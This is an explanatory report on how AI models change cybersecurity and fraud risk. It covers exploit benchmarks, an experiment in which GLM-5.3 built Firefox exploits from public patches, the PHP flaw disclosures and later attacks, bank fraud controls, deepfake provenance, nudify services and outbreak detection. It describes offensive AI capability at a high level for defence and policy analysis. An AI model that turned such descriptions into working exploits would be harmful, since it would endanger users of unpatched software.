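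Anthropic's own tests suggest that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were about equally good at one important task, building complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic wasn't a neutral tester, because it competes with Z.ai and had argued for restricting such models, though the comparison doesn't flatter its own model.

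Hacktron got a different result when it gave several models a harder task, adapting an exploit for the PHP flaws to a new target. The leading closed models succeeded within hours, while the open models it tested failed. Models with equal benchmark scores may therefore differ in their ability to carry out real attacks, although Hacktron expects that gap to narrow.

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap. Its researchers told the model which version of Firefox to attack and let it read the changes Mozilla had since made in its public code. The model had to pick out the security fixes, work out the flaws behind them and build an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that the model succeeded against all six Firefox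 releases between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000.

The six successes are not fully independent, because GLM-5.3 rediscovered and used the same previously unknown flaw to escape the sandbox each time. The fixes gave it only the other part of each attack. Mozilla closed the sandbox flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The experiment shows the danger of the patch gap when combined with an undiscovered flaw. It also shows that Mozilla's intensive search in the spring had not found every flaw.

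Epoch AI spent roughly $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. The cost of an attack therefore differed greatly between the two browsers, even with the same model. A hundredfold increase in cost would deter many criminals, but not a government.

Lambert points out that an attacker would also need to get victims to open the malicious page. This is a real obstacle, but phishing messages are designed to overcome it.

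Mozilla responded on 29 October with a plan to make its fixes less useful to attackers (Thomas, *Firefox*). An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the process that displays a page and another to escape the sandbox around it. Mozilla will try to publish fixes for those two layers at different times, so that an attacker who learns of one flaw has fewer clues about the other. It already keeps some of its tests private until users have the update, because a test can reveal what triggers a flaw. Holding back a fix means users get it later, and keeping tests private makes Mozilla's work somewhat less open.

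### The October disclosures

Between 16 and 23 October, serious problems in five widely used products and services became public, and commentators began to speak of "Black October".

In early August, Plex released a fix for flaws in Plex Media Server, which people use to stream films from a home computer. Many owners still hadn't installed the fix when a researcher published details of the flaws. Attackers started using the flaws within about a day, mostly to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

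On 17 October, another researcher reported weak keys at eMudhra, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. An attacker with such a key could have impersonated legitimate sites. Google's Chrome blocked the keys within two hours, and nobody has reported any malicious use. Google could protect every Chrome user centrally, whereas Plex had to rely on each owner to act.

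On 21 October, fixes also came out for GitLab, PHP and the compression software Brotli. The PHP flaws caused far more alarm than the others. Much of the following timeline comes from the PHP Foundation's account, as Xataka and Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relay it. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports a way to exploit PHP |
| 24 August | Wiz reports its own findings |
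| 17 October | Amazon's decoy systems record the first known attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project brings the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its demonstration by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
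| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fix to everyone |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds both flaws to its list of those that attackers are using |
| 30 October | A campaign against Check Point's security gateways begins |
| 19 November | The PHP project fixes 18 more flaws |

The leak of 20 October can't explain the attempt three days earlier. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). Someone who knew about them may have revealed them, or the attacker may have found them independently. Xataka notes that nothing so far shows AI was responsible.

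The leak seems to have been largely an accident. The consultant who posted the catalogue numbers on the forum Hacker News said he wanted to warn other PHP users and hadn't known the numbers were secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the fix early so that it could prepare. Its chief executive defended publishing the fix more than six hours ahead of schedule and said he had first consulted other researchers. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix before most users could install it.

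Coordinated disclosure depends on every distributor and researcher involved keeping a vulnerability secret for weeks. AI makes a partial leak more damaging, because attackers need fewer clues and less time to work out the rest. Telling fewer people would make leaks less likely, but fewer distributors would then have the fix ready when the vulnerability is made public.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on rules against the known attacks about nine hours before the fix was public, including for non-paying customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Such rules don't repair the software, and a new variant of the attack may get past them. *News Archive* (2026), the PHP project's bulletin, lists several settings that reduce exposure but warns that only an update makes an installation safe.

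### Millions of attempts and few confirmed break-ins

On the day of the release, many experts expected serious harm. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont predicted "a mass of incidents", and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking offline any system they couldn't fix right away, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, counted thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and then millions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. These figures mostly reflect automated scanning, in which one person can probe a vast number of sites, so they don't measure how many attackers there were or how many had a working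 method.

Confirmed successes came later and were far fewer. The security company Sophos reported a break-in at a customer, then withdrew the report on 22 October after finding only scanning and failed attempts, as ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* recounts. Wiz saw no complete, successful attack in its data. On 26 October, the security firm Dream Research described the first well-documented break-ins, a campaign that had taken control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Palo Alto's researchers verified the attackers' tools and results. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government, according to Arghire (2026) in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*.

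The next campaign did more damage. From 30 October, attackers used the PHP flaws to get into Check Point gateways, devices that protect company networks. In some cases they then ran a wiper, a program that destroys data (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploited in Destructive Check Point Gateway Attacks*, 2026). They started with Israeli organisations and widened the campaign on 2 November. Check Point saw them use a second, previously unreported flaw in its own software against several dozen customers (24-ore, *Hakerët shfrytëzojnë dobësitë PHP2Shell në pajisjet Check Point*, 2026). Some of the tools point to a group with links to China, but Check Point considers the evidence too weak to attribute the attacks confidently.

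The Check Point campaign began nine days after the PHP fix was released, so it exploited the patch gap. Wiz found that the number of exposed machines with the PHP flaws fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. If s stayed at 67% in the earlier calculation, more searching would start to help defenders only after each side could find about three-quarters of all flaws.

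Break-ins have been few partly because the attack is hard to carry out. Modern systems place a program's code at unpredictable locations in memory, so an exploit that works on one server usually fails on the next. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that most of the attack code circulating in public, much of it written with AI, didn't work reliably. If he is right, AI raised the number of attempts more than their chance of success, as it may have done in the laboratory and hacking trials. But the security firm VulnCheck built an exploit that got past this memory protection on several versions of PHP.

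Defence was also disruptive. The UK took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency shut down the website that carried its advice. AI-assisted discovery therefore harms organisations partly by forcing emergency work on them, whether or not anyone attacks them. Some experts told ITPro in November that people had exaggerated the threat. Others could reply that few break-ins occurred because so many administrators took the threat seriously, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't.

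### Would an open-weight Mythos in April have been tolerable?

Shortly before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. He conceded that security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends. His main evidence was that little seemed to have changed in the month since GLM-5.3 had reached the same level.

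Lambert was answering people who had expected much worse. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" once such capabilities spread. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had predicted chaos because attackers would be able to exploit unknown flaws in almost all software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's forecast more reasonable than Wiblin's.

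One weakness of the comparison with GLM-5.3 is that its weights came out after defenders had spent about five months repairing software with Mythos Preview and other models. If the weights of Mythos Preview had been public from the first day, attackers could have begun searching for flaws at the same time as defenders, and some of the flaws that Mozilla and others fixed over the summer would still have been open. The calm in September may therefore partly result from the restriction that Lambert thinks mattered little.

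The PHP flaws give his view better support. They stayed open until 21 October, weeks after GLM-5.3's release, in software that runs on most websites. Attackers had a strong incentive to look for flaws like these, yet the unexplained attempt of 17 October is the only known sign that anyone other than the finders and maintainers had a method before the leak. Finding the flaws and working out how to exploit them took experts using some of the best closed models. Having the weights of a capable model was evidently not enough for most attackers.

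By 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains its software, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. The remaining disagreement is partly about words, since one person could call several dozen attacked companies and a week of emergency repairs manageable and another could call them severe.

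Events up to late November contradict the worst fear, that an open-weight model of this ability would cripple widely used services within weeks. They don't show how much attackers use such models. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the servers of the group that attacked the firewalls, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Private use of an open-weight model is hard to trace, spies try to stay hidden, and Card told ITPro that earlier break-ins may still come to light.

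Nobody knows how long the phase that favours attackers will last. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on 22 October that things would get "a lot worse before they get better" and that defenders had to hold on for about 18 months. He gave no calculation for that figure. Sundararajan warns that AI companies stand to profit from selling both the models that find flaws and the protection against them.

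The number of undiscovered flaws matters more than anyone's forecast. On 19 November, the PHP project fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The security firm Depthfirst had found at least one of them with AI. All 18 can be exploited only with unusual settings or setups, as one would expect if researchers had already found the worst flaws. But one release is weak evidence that undiscovered flaws are running out.

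### Repairs that don't depend on winning each race

Some measures reduce the number of flaws in the first place. The two PHP flaws and the one in Brotli all involved errors in how a program handles memory. Older languages such as C and C++ leave much of the work of managing memory to the programmer, and a mistake can let an attacker change what the program does. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically.

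Google has good evidence that switching to memory-safe languages helps. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android phone software in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as developers wrote more of their new code in these languages. Google left most of the old code alone, reasoning that code becomes safer with time as people find its flaws. There is now some reason to doubt this, because AI has since found flaws in Firefox and PHP that had survived for 15 years or more. Mozilla, which helped develop Rust, says that it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaws, though very common ones.

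In formal verification, engineers describe mathematically what a program should do, then prove that the code does it for every possible input. This used to take so much expert work that few projects tried it. Anthropic announced on 22 October that it had used AI-assisted verification to check more than 100 open-source libraries and had found errors that trillions of ordinary test runs had missed.

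A proof shows only that software matches a mathematical description, and that description may be wrong. Sundararajan, who works on formal verification, calls this the problem of capturing intent, since a person still has to judge whether the description matches what the developers meant. Every description also leaves something out, such as the behaviour of the hardware, and an attacker can look for flaws there. Verification is therefore most promising for small components with a clear purpose, such as the code that decompresses a file.

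Automatic updates raise s, the share of fixes that systems have installed, so they help with every discovered flaw, whatever its cause. Mozilla recently moved Firefox's minor updates from monthly to weekly. GitLab repaired the servers it runs for customers before it disclosed its October flaw, so those customers had no patch gap, while organisations that ran their own copy had to install the fix quickly.

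Faster updates leave less time for testing, and a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Releasing an update to a small share of machines first would catch many such errors, but it would leave the rest exposed for a few more hours or days, which is riskier now that exploits take only hours to build.

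Automatic updates also can't help a device whose manufacturer has stopped issuing them. The PHP project took the unusual step of publishing fixes for three versions it no longer supports, but someone still has to build those fixes into each product. Owners of devices that never get a fix can replace them when possible and, until then, keep the management pages off the public internet, which would have stopped many of the attacks on Palo Alto firewalls.

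## What protects people from AI-assisted fraud, impersonation and intimate-image abuse?

Criminals can talk someone into sending money, copy a relative's voice, or turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual one without exploiting a software flaw. Cheap or free AI tools are already good enough for all of this, so protection depends mostly on banks, online platforms, the law and the habits of the people targeted.

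### What the loss figures measure

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that Americans reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. The FBI counted AI separately for the first time. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, sorts losses by type of fraud instead. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, looks for images of child sexual abuse online and gets them removed. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the IWF's half-year figures and also covers Report Remove, a service for children whose sexual images are online.

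| Source and period | What it counts | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Part linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | Complaints of online crime | 1,008,597 | 859,532 in 2024 | 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million |
| UK Finance, first half of 2026 | Losses to payment fraud | £659.5 million | 8% lower a year before | Not separated |
| IWF, first half of 2026 | AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse | 6,310 | Just over 4,500 in all of 2025 | All |
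| Report Remove, first half of 2026 | Children's reports of faked or altered sexual images of themselves | 420 | 397 in all of 2025 | Unknown |

AI-related losses reported to the FBI came to $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud, the costliest type, $632 million involved AI, and the FBI says the true number may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. SecureWorld calls the $893 million a minimum because victims often can't tell whether software wrote the messages that deceived them.

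It is at best a lower bound on fraud that involves AI. It is not a lower bound on losses that AI caused, because someone who paid after hearing a cloned voice might also have paid a human impersonator. Measuring how much AI added would require knowing how many of these frauds would have worked without it, which no complaint form can record.

The IWF's count depends on how hard analysts search and whether they can still recognise AI images, and it excludes video. With videos included, the total for 2025 was 8,029, up 14% on 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The children's reports include images altered with ordinary editing software, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

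### Call-backs and name checks

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers worth about $25 million after a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. They were all deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. A call-back check might have prevented the loss. In this check, the employee hangs up and phones the person who supposedly made the request, using a number from the company's own records, not one from the message. A more convincing fake wouldn't defeat the check, because the criminal would also have to control the real finance chief's phone. Families can use the same check when a relative seems to call in distress.

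British banks run a similar automatic check, called Confirmation of Payee. Before a transfer, it compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account.

Losses suggest that such checks help against some scams but hardly at all against others. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick customers into making a transfer themselves. In some cases, the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as a solicitor, and the criminal diverts the money. These scams, which include impersonation of banks, police and bosses, fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter (about £139 million) in 2025. In other cases, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster offering a fake investment, product or romance. Losses to these scams rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million.

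British losses from diverted payments fell while AI made it much easier to imitate a bank or a boss. UK Finance credits investment in prevention and customer education. It has an interest in saying so, but the pattern fits what the checks can and can't do. Phoning to confirm a request doesn't protect the victim of a fake investment, because the "adviser" who answers is the fraudster.

### Delays, limits and detection by banks

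Bank transfers in Britain usually arrive within seconds, so a criminal can move the money on before the victim has second thoughts. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the bank time to ask questions and the customer time to talk to someone else. A daily transfer limit reduces the loss from each successful fraud and forces the criminal to keep up the deception for longer to steal more.

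Both are most useful against scams that involve repeated payments. UK Finance told LBC (*APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year*, 2026) that victims of romance scams can make around 10 payments before they realise what is happening. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of stopping each payment. If those chances were independent, the bank would have a 49% chance of stopping at least one of the first three payments and an 89% chance of stopping at least one of ten. In practice they aren't independent, because a victim who trusts the criminal will reassure the bank every time. The early payments are also often too small to look unusual.

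Banks choose which payments to hold using software that compares each one with the customer's usual behaviour and with known fraud. Some also get live signals from mobile networks, which can help reveal that a customer is on the phone to a scammer while making the transfer. Banks also look for mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. In branches, trained staff can call the police. UK Finance says this stopped £58.8 million from being stolen in 2025.

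Detection works best on unauthorised fraud, where someone other than the customer makes the payment. Banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted to steal this way in 2025, according to UK Finance. Criminals responded by committing more frauds. The number of card fraud cases reached a record in 2025, while the average loss per case fell to £158, from £410 in 2015, partly because one-time passcodes made large thefts harder. Across all unauthorised fraud in 2025, cases rose 11% and losses fell 5%. In terms of N × p × D, N rose and D fell by slightly more. Less money was lost, but more people had to cancel cards and report thefts.

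### A large test of phishing training

Many organisations try to teach staff to recognise scams, usually by sending fake phishing emails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. They randomly assigned staff to one of several kinds of training or to a control group that received no lessons.

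On average, trained employees failed the phishing simulations only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more, with under 2% of recipients clicking on a request to update their Outlook password and about 31% on a supposed change to the holiday policy. By the end, more than half of the staff had clicked at least once. How often employees failed had no significant link to how recently they had completed their yearly security course.

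One reason is that most people spent less than a minute on the lesson, and many closed it immediately. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but they chose to complete it, so they may already have been more careful.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier study at a large company, had more discouraging results. Among people offered this kind of training, 801 clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 among those not offered it. The training may have given some people who were offered it a false sense of safety. Smaller experiments have had better results. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), an experiment with 355 university members, training people to pause and think about a message made them less likely to give up their passwords. However, the experiment tested them ten days later, so it provides little evidence about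 the following months.

All of these trials tested training as organisations commonly deliver it, so a better course might work. But AI can now write each employee the kind of tailored, plausible message that fooled 31% of hospital staff. Ho and colleagues recommend spending more on technical protection, such as password managers that won't fill in a password on the wrong website. The company study did find that staff can help by reporting suspicious emails. When a few employees report one quickly, the security team can delete it from everyone else's inbox.

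### Making banks repay victims

In October 2024, the UK made it compulsory for banks and other payment firms to reimburse victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. According to Seers at Reuters in June 2026, it was still the only country to do so. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, which compensates the victim and gives both banks a reason to prevent the fraud. The change was greatest for receiving banks. If a criminal opens a mule account and collects £10,000 from a victim, the bank that let them open it now owes £5,000.

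The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, which is enough for more than 99% of claims. Banks may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent. The rule does not cover payments abroad, transfers within the same bank or most payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which designed the reimbursement scheme, reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost in covered scams in the scheme's first 18 months. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the share of losses reimbursed across scams inside and outside the scheme rose from 54% to 65%.

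It also found, more surprisingly, that fraud itself fell. In the year after the rule began, the value of APP scams sent through the UK's main instant payment system was about 21% lower than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no control group. Frontier Economics instead checked whether fraud fell most where the new incentive was strongest, and found that it did. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway, which could explain some of this. But firms also described what they had changed, and one called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls.

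Some fraud may have shifted to payments the rule doesn't cover, which could cancel much of the gain. Losses to APP scams with payments abroad, which are not covered, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If all of that had moved from covered payments, the net fall would be only £34 million a year, less than the £44–56 million the rule costs firms in prevention and administration. Frontier Economics compares those costs with the full £73 million fall and estimates a net benefit of £17–29 million. It considers this conservative because fraud would probably have grown without the rule and many of the larger scams had yet to come to light.

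UK Finance, however, reported that APP losses rose 19% in 2025. Both findings can be true, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months to report it, so many of the 2025 cases began before the rule did. This delay is a weaker explanation for 2026. Losses in the first half were 22% higher than a year earlier, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026) reports that losses to purchase scams rose 24%. People usually notice these scams within weeks, when their goods don't arrive. The early fall in losses may therefore not have lasted, although the totals include payments that the rule doesn't cover.

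#### Do victims become less careful?

Critics of the scheme worried about moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A customer has less reason to check whether a cheap phone advertised on a marketplace exists if the bank will repay the money.

The regulator sees no sign of moral hazard. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and the share has recently fallen to 2%. But that share partly reflects how strictly banks apply the test, so it is a poor measure of how careful people are. Frontier Economics also found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour affected the level of fraud. One possible reason is that only 24% of consumers know about the policy, so moral hazard could still appear as awareness grows.

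Even then, people are unlikely to become completely careless. They don't know in advance that they are dealing with a criminal, and repayment doesn't undo the shame or broken trust after a romance scam. The existing incentive problem is with online platforms and telecoms companies, which don't have to repay victims under this rule. In 2025, 66% of APP cases began online and 17% through telecoms companies.

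### Proving what is genuine

Three methods are meant to help people tell whether AI made a suspicious recording or image. Content provenance attaches a record of a file's origin. In Content Credentials, the most widely adopted standard, a camera or editing program adds a signed statement of how the file was made and what changed afterwards. Altering the file without updating the statement breaks the signature. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI generator puts into the image or sound. AI-content detection uses software trained to recognize typical traces of AI, so it doesn't depend on the generator marking the file.

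Open-weight generators weaken all of these except the signing of genuine files. A company that hosts a model can watermark all of the model's output. As Tse and colleagues explain, people who run a model on their own computers can leave the watermark out or remove one built into the weights. Detectors also become less reliable, because they learn from the output of known generators, and users can modify an open model or keep generating new outputs until one passes.

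When fakes are rare, most of the alarms from even a fairly accurate detector can be false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine images, and 1% of the images it checks are fake. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. A bank could still use such a tool to select cases for a closer look, but a platform that deleted everything the tool flagged would mostly delete genuine images.

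Provenance is more useful for confirming genuine material than for exposing fakes. A news agency can sign its pictures, and readers can check that nobody has altered them since. The signature doesn't prove that the scene wasn't staged. A missing signature is little evidence that a picture is fake, because most cameras don't add one and many websites remove it during upload.

The spread of fakes also helps people who want to deny real evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely dismissed the story as misinformation gained support when the report was in text, but generally not when it was on video. The researchers collected their data before convincing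 AI video was common, so false denials of video may work better today.

Stricter demands for provenance could make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. A witness who films police violence on an old phone, or who removes identifying data out of fear, would have a genuine recording without credentials. Courts and journalists can still look for other recordings of the same event, ask for the original device and question witnesses. But these checks take days, and a person who falsely denies a recording may only need to be believed until an election.

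### Tools that make intimate images

Labelling a fake sexual image as AI-generated barely helps the person it shows, because the image is humiliating even when classmates or colleagues know it is fake. Governments have therefore concentrated on the tools that make these images and on removing the images themselves.

The EU has banned AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December 2026. The UK has made it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model, and developing one carries up to five years in prison. These laws mostly restrict the technology rather than help society adapt to it, and they can't stop people from using the open-weight image generators they already run at home.

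But many offenders don't have the skill or patience for that. They use "nudify" websites and apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude for a small fee. The publication Indicator examined 85 such sites in 2025 and estimated that they had 18.5 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year. The sites need advertising, hosting, login systems and payment processing, and large companies supply most of these. Indicator found that 62 of the sites used services from Amazon or Cloudflare and 54 used Google's login.

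Pressure on these suppliers makes misuse harder for casual users without changing the models. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in 2024, and several went offline or blocked visitors from California. Meta sued the company behind one app in 2025 after it repeatedly got ads past Meta's review. That case shows the weakness of this approach, since an operator can return with a new name and account. Payment companies may be harder to replace than advertising platforms, although some sites accept cryptocurrency.

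Families can also make photos harder to obtain. The IWF and Britain's National Crime Agency advise parents not to post pictures of their children publicly. But this means potential victims have to withdraw from ordinary social life, and a classmate can still take their picture with a phone.

### The 48-hour removal duty

Once an image is online, the main remedy is to take it down before more people see or copy it. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek fines from platforms that don't comply.

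Platforms usually find copies of a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint with that of each upload. This works well for a leaked photograph, which exists in one version, but less well for AI images, because an abuser can generate a new one with a different fingerprint in seconds.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, objects that the duty will lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Platforms have 48 hours to decide, and deleting is the safer choice because they risk a fine for wrongly leaving an image up but are protected if they remove a lawful one in good faith. The Act doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal, and it sets no specific penalty for false requests. President Trump added to the worry when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative,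 which has fought for years to make this abuse a crime, also opposed the removal provision as too easy to misuse. Private messaging raises another concern, because a service can't inspect encrypted images without weakening everyone's privacy.

Supporters can reply that the duty covers a narrow category. A request needs a signature and a statement that the person shown believes in good faith that they didn't consent. An AI image counts only if a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from a real one, which leaves out most cartoons and satire. Wrongly removing a lawful picture also does less lasting harm than leaving an abusive one up, because a platform can restore the lawful picture later, but nobody can recall the abusive one once others have saved it. This is a good reason to remove images quickly, but not to leave out an appeal. Letting the uploader contest a decision after removal would protect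 lawful speech without keeping abusive images up longer.

Early enforcement has mostly tested the Act's criminal ban on publishing these images. In April 2026, an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under the Act, in a case that included AI-generated sexual images of people he knew. His conviction may deter others who publish under their own names or can be traced. It came before the removal duty took effect, so it can't resolve the dispute over the 48-hour deadline. Resolving that would require figures from platforms on how many valid requests they met in time and how many lawful images they deleted.

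## How can damage be limited after an attack on public health or infrastructure succeeds?

When an attack disables a hospital's computers or releases a virus, the damage keeps growing while people respond, and the response itself can do harm. With fraud, by contrast, a bank can repay the victim once the theft is over.

In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, with ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. The company and the hospitals had to stop the ransomware from reaching more machines, look after patients without the usual tests, and rebuild the systems. More generally, the aims after an attack are to limit the spread of harm, keep essential services running, and restore what people have lost or compensate them for it. These aims can conflict, because disconnecting every computer stops malicious software from spreading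 but also cuts doctors off from test results. Similarly, closing schools slows a virus but keeps some nurses at home with their children.

Keeping services running can also use up scarce supplies. Without the Synnovis systems, hospitals took much longer to match blood to patients, so they used more type O blood, which doctors can give to most people. The National Health Service then had to appeal for donors. Hospitals still postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations and other procedures.

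### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide protection against the worst disasters into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen, response makes it less likely to reach a global scale, and resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe kills everyone. The overall probability is

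p = c × g × e

where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

The same structure also applies to smaller disasters if the last layer is defined as recovering from a large disruption before it causes lasting loss. Avoidance and defence then count as prevention, and remedy includes response and resilience.

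Suppose an attack on a region's hospitals has a 10% chance of succeeding, a successful attack has a 50% chance of spreading across the region, and a regional failure has a 20% chance of causing lasting damage. The overall chance of lasting damage is then 1%. Cutting the first probability by five percentage points halves that chance, but cutting the second by five points reduces it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how many times they can halve each probability. The cheapest ways to reduce any one probability eventually run out, so a large budget should usually cover all three.

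A response can achieve more when a disaster grows gradually. An epidemic grows in many small steps, and each is a chance to interrupt it. An attack on a shared supplier such as Synnovis can disable many hospitals at once, so most of the useful work has to be done beforehand.

### What nine days are worth

If cases double every T days, an outbreak that starts with C₀ cases has C₀ × 2^(t/T) cases after t days. When T is three days, cases grow eightfold in nine days. Responding nine days earlier would then mean one-eighth as many cases when the response begins, for example 100 instead of 800. The benefit is much smaller when an outbreak grows slowly.

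| Cases double every | Cases at the start of the response if it begins nine days earlier |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 12.5% of the later number |
| 7 days | 41% |
| 45 days | 87% |

This calculation gives the number of cases when the response begins. The effect on the final total may be very different. If the response only slows the virus, nearly as many people may eventually catch it, over a longer period. If the response stops the virus, the advantage lasts. It can exceed a factor of eight, because health workers may be able to trace the contacts of 100 patients but not of 800.

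The calculation also leaves out false alarms, the cost of the response, and changes in behaviour that slow the spread before any government acts. A deliberate attack could also infect many people at the outset. If it began with eight times as many infections as a natural outbreak, the nine days gained by better detection would only offset the larger start.

### Looking for outbreaks in sewage

Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak early, because infected people often shed a virus in their faeces before they see a doctor, and many never see one. A sample from one sewage works can cover hundreds of thousands of people, including those without symptoms. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered extra vaccine doses to children aged one to nine in the city, although nobody had reported a case of paralysis.

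That kind of test looks for a virus chosen in advance. Australia's new national programme also concentrates on known diseases such as COVID-19 and influenza, according to the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *National Wastewater Surveillance Program* (2026). Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody thought to look for. This matters for deliberate attacks because an attacker may choose or design an unexpected pathogen.

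Detection is difficult because most of the material comes from harmless bacteria. If one fragment in 100 million belongs to a new virus, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will find about ten from the virus. Earlier in the outbreak, when a tenth as many people carry the virus, it will find only about one, so earlier warning requires paying for more sequencing. Analysts also have to recognise the fragment as dangerous, either because it resembles a known pathogen or because it becomes more common every week.

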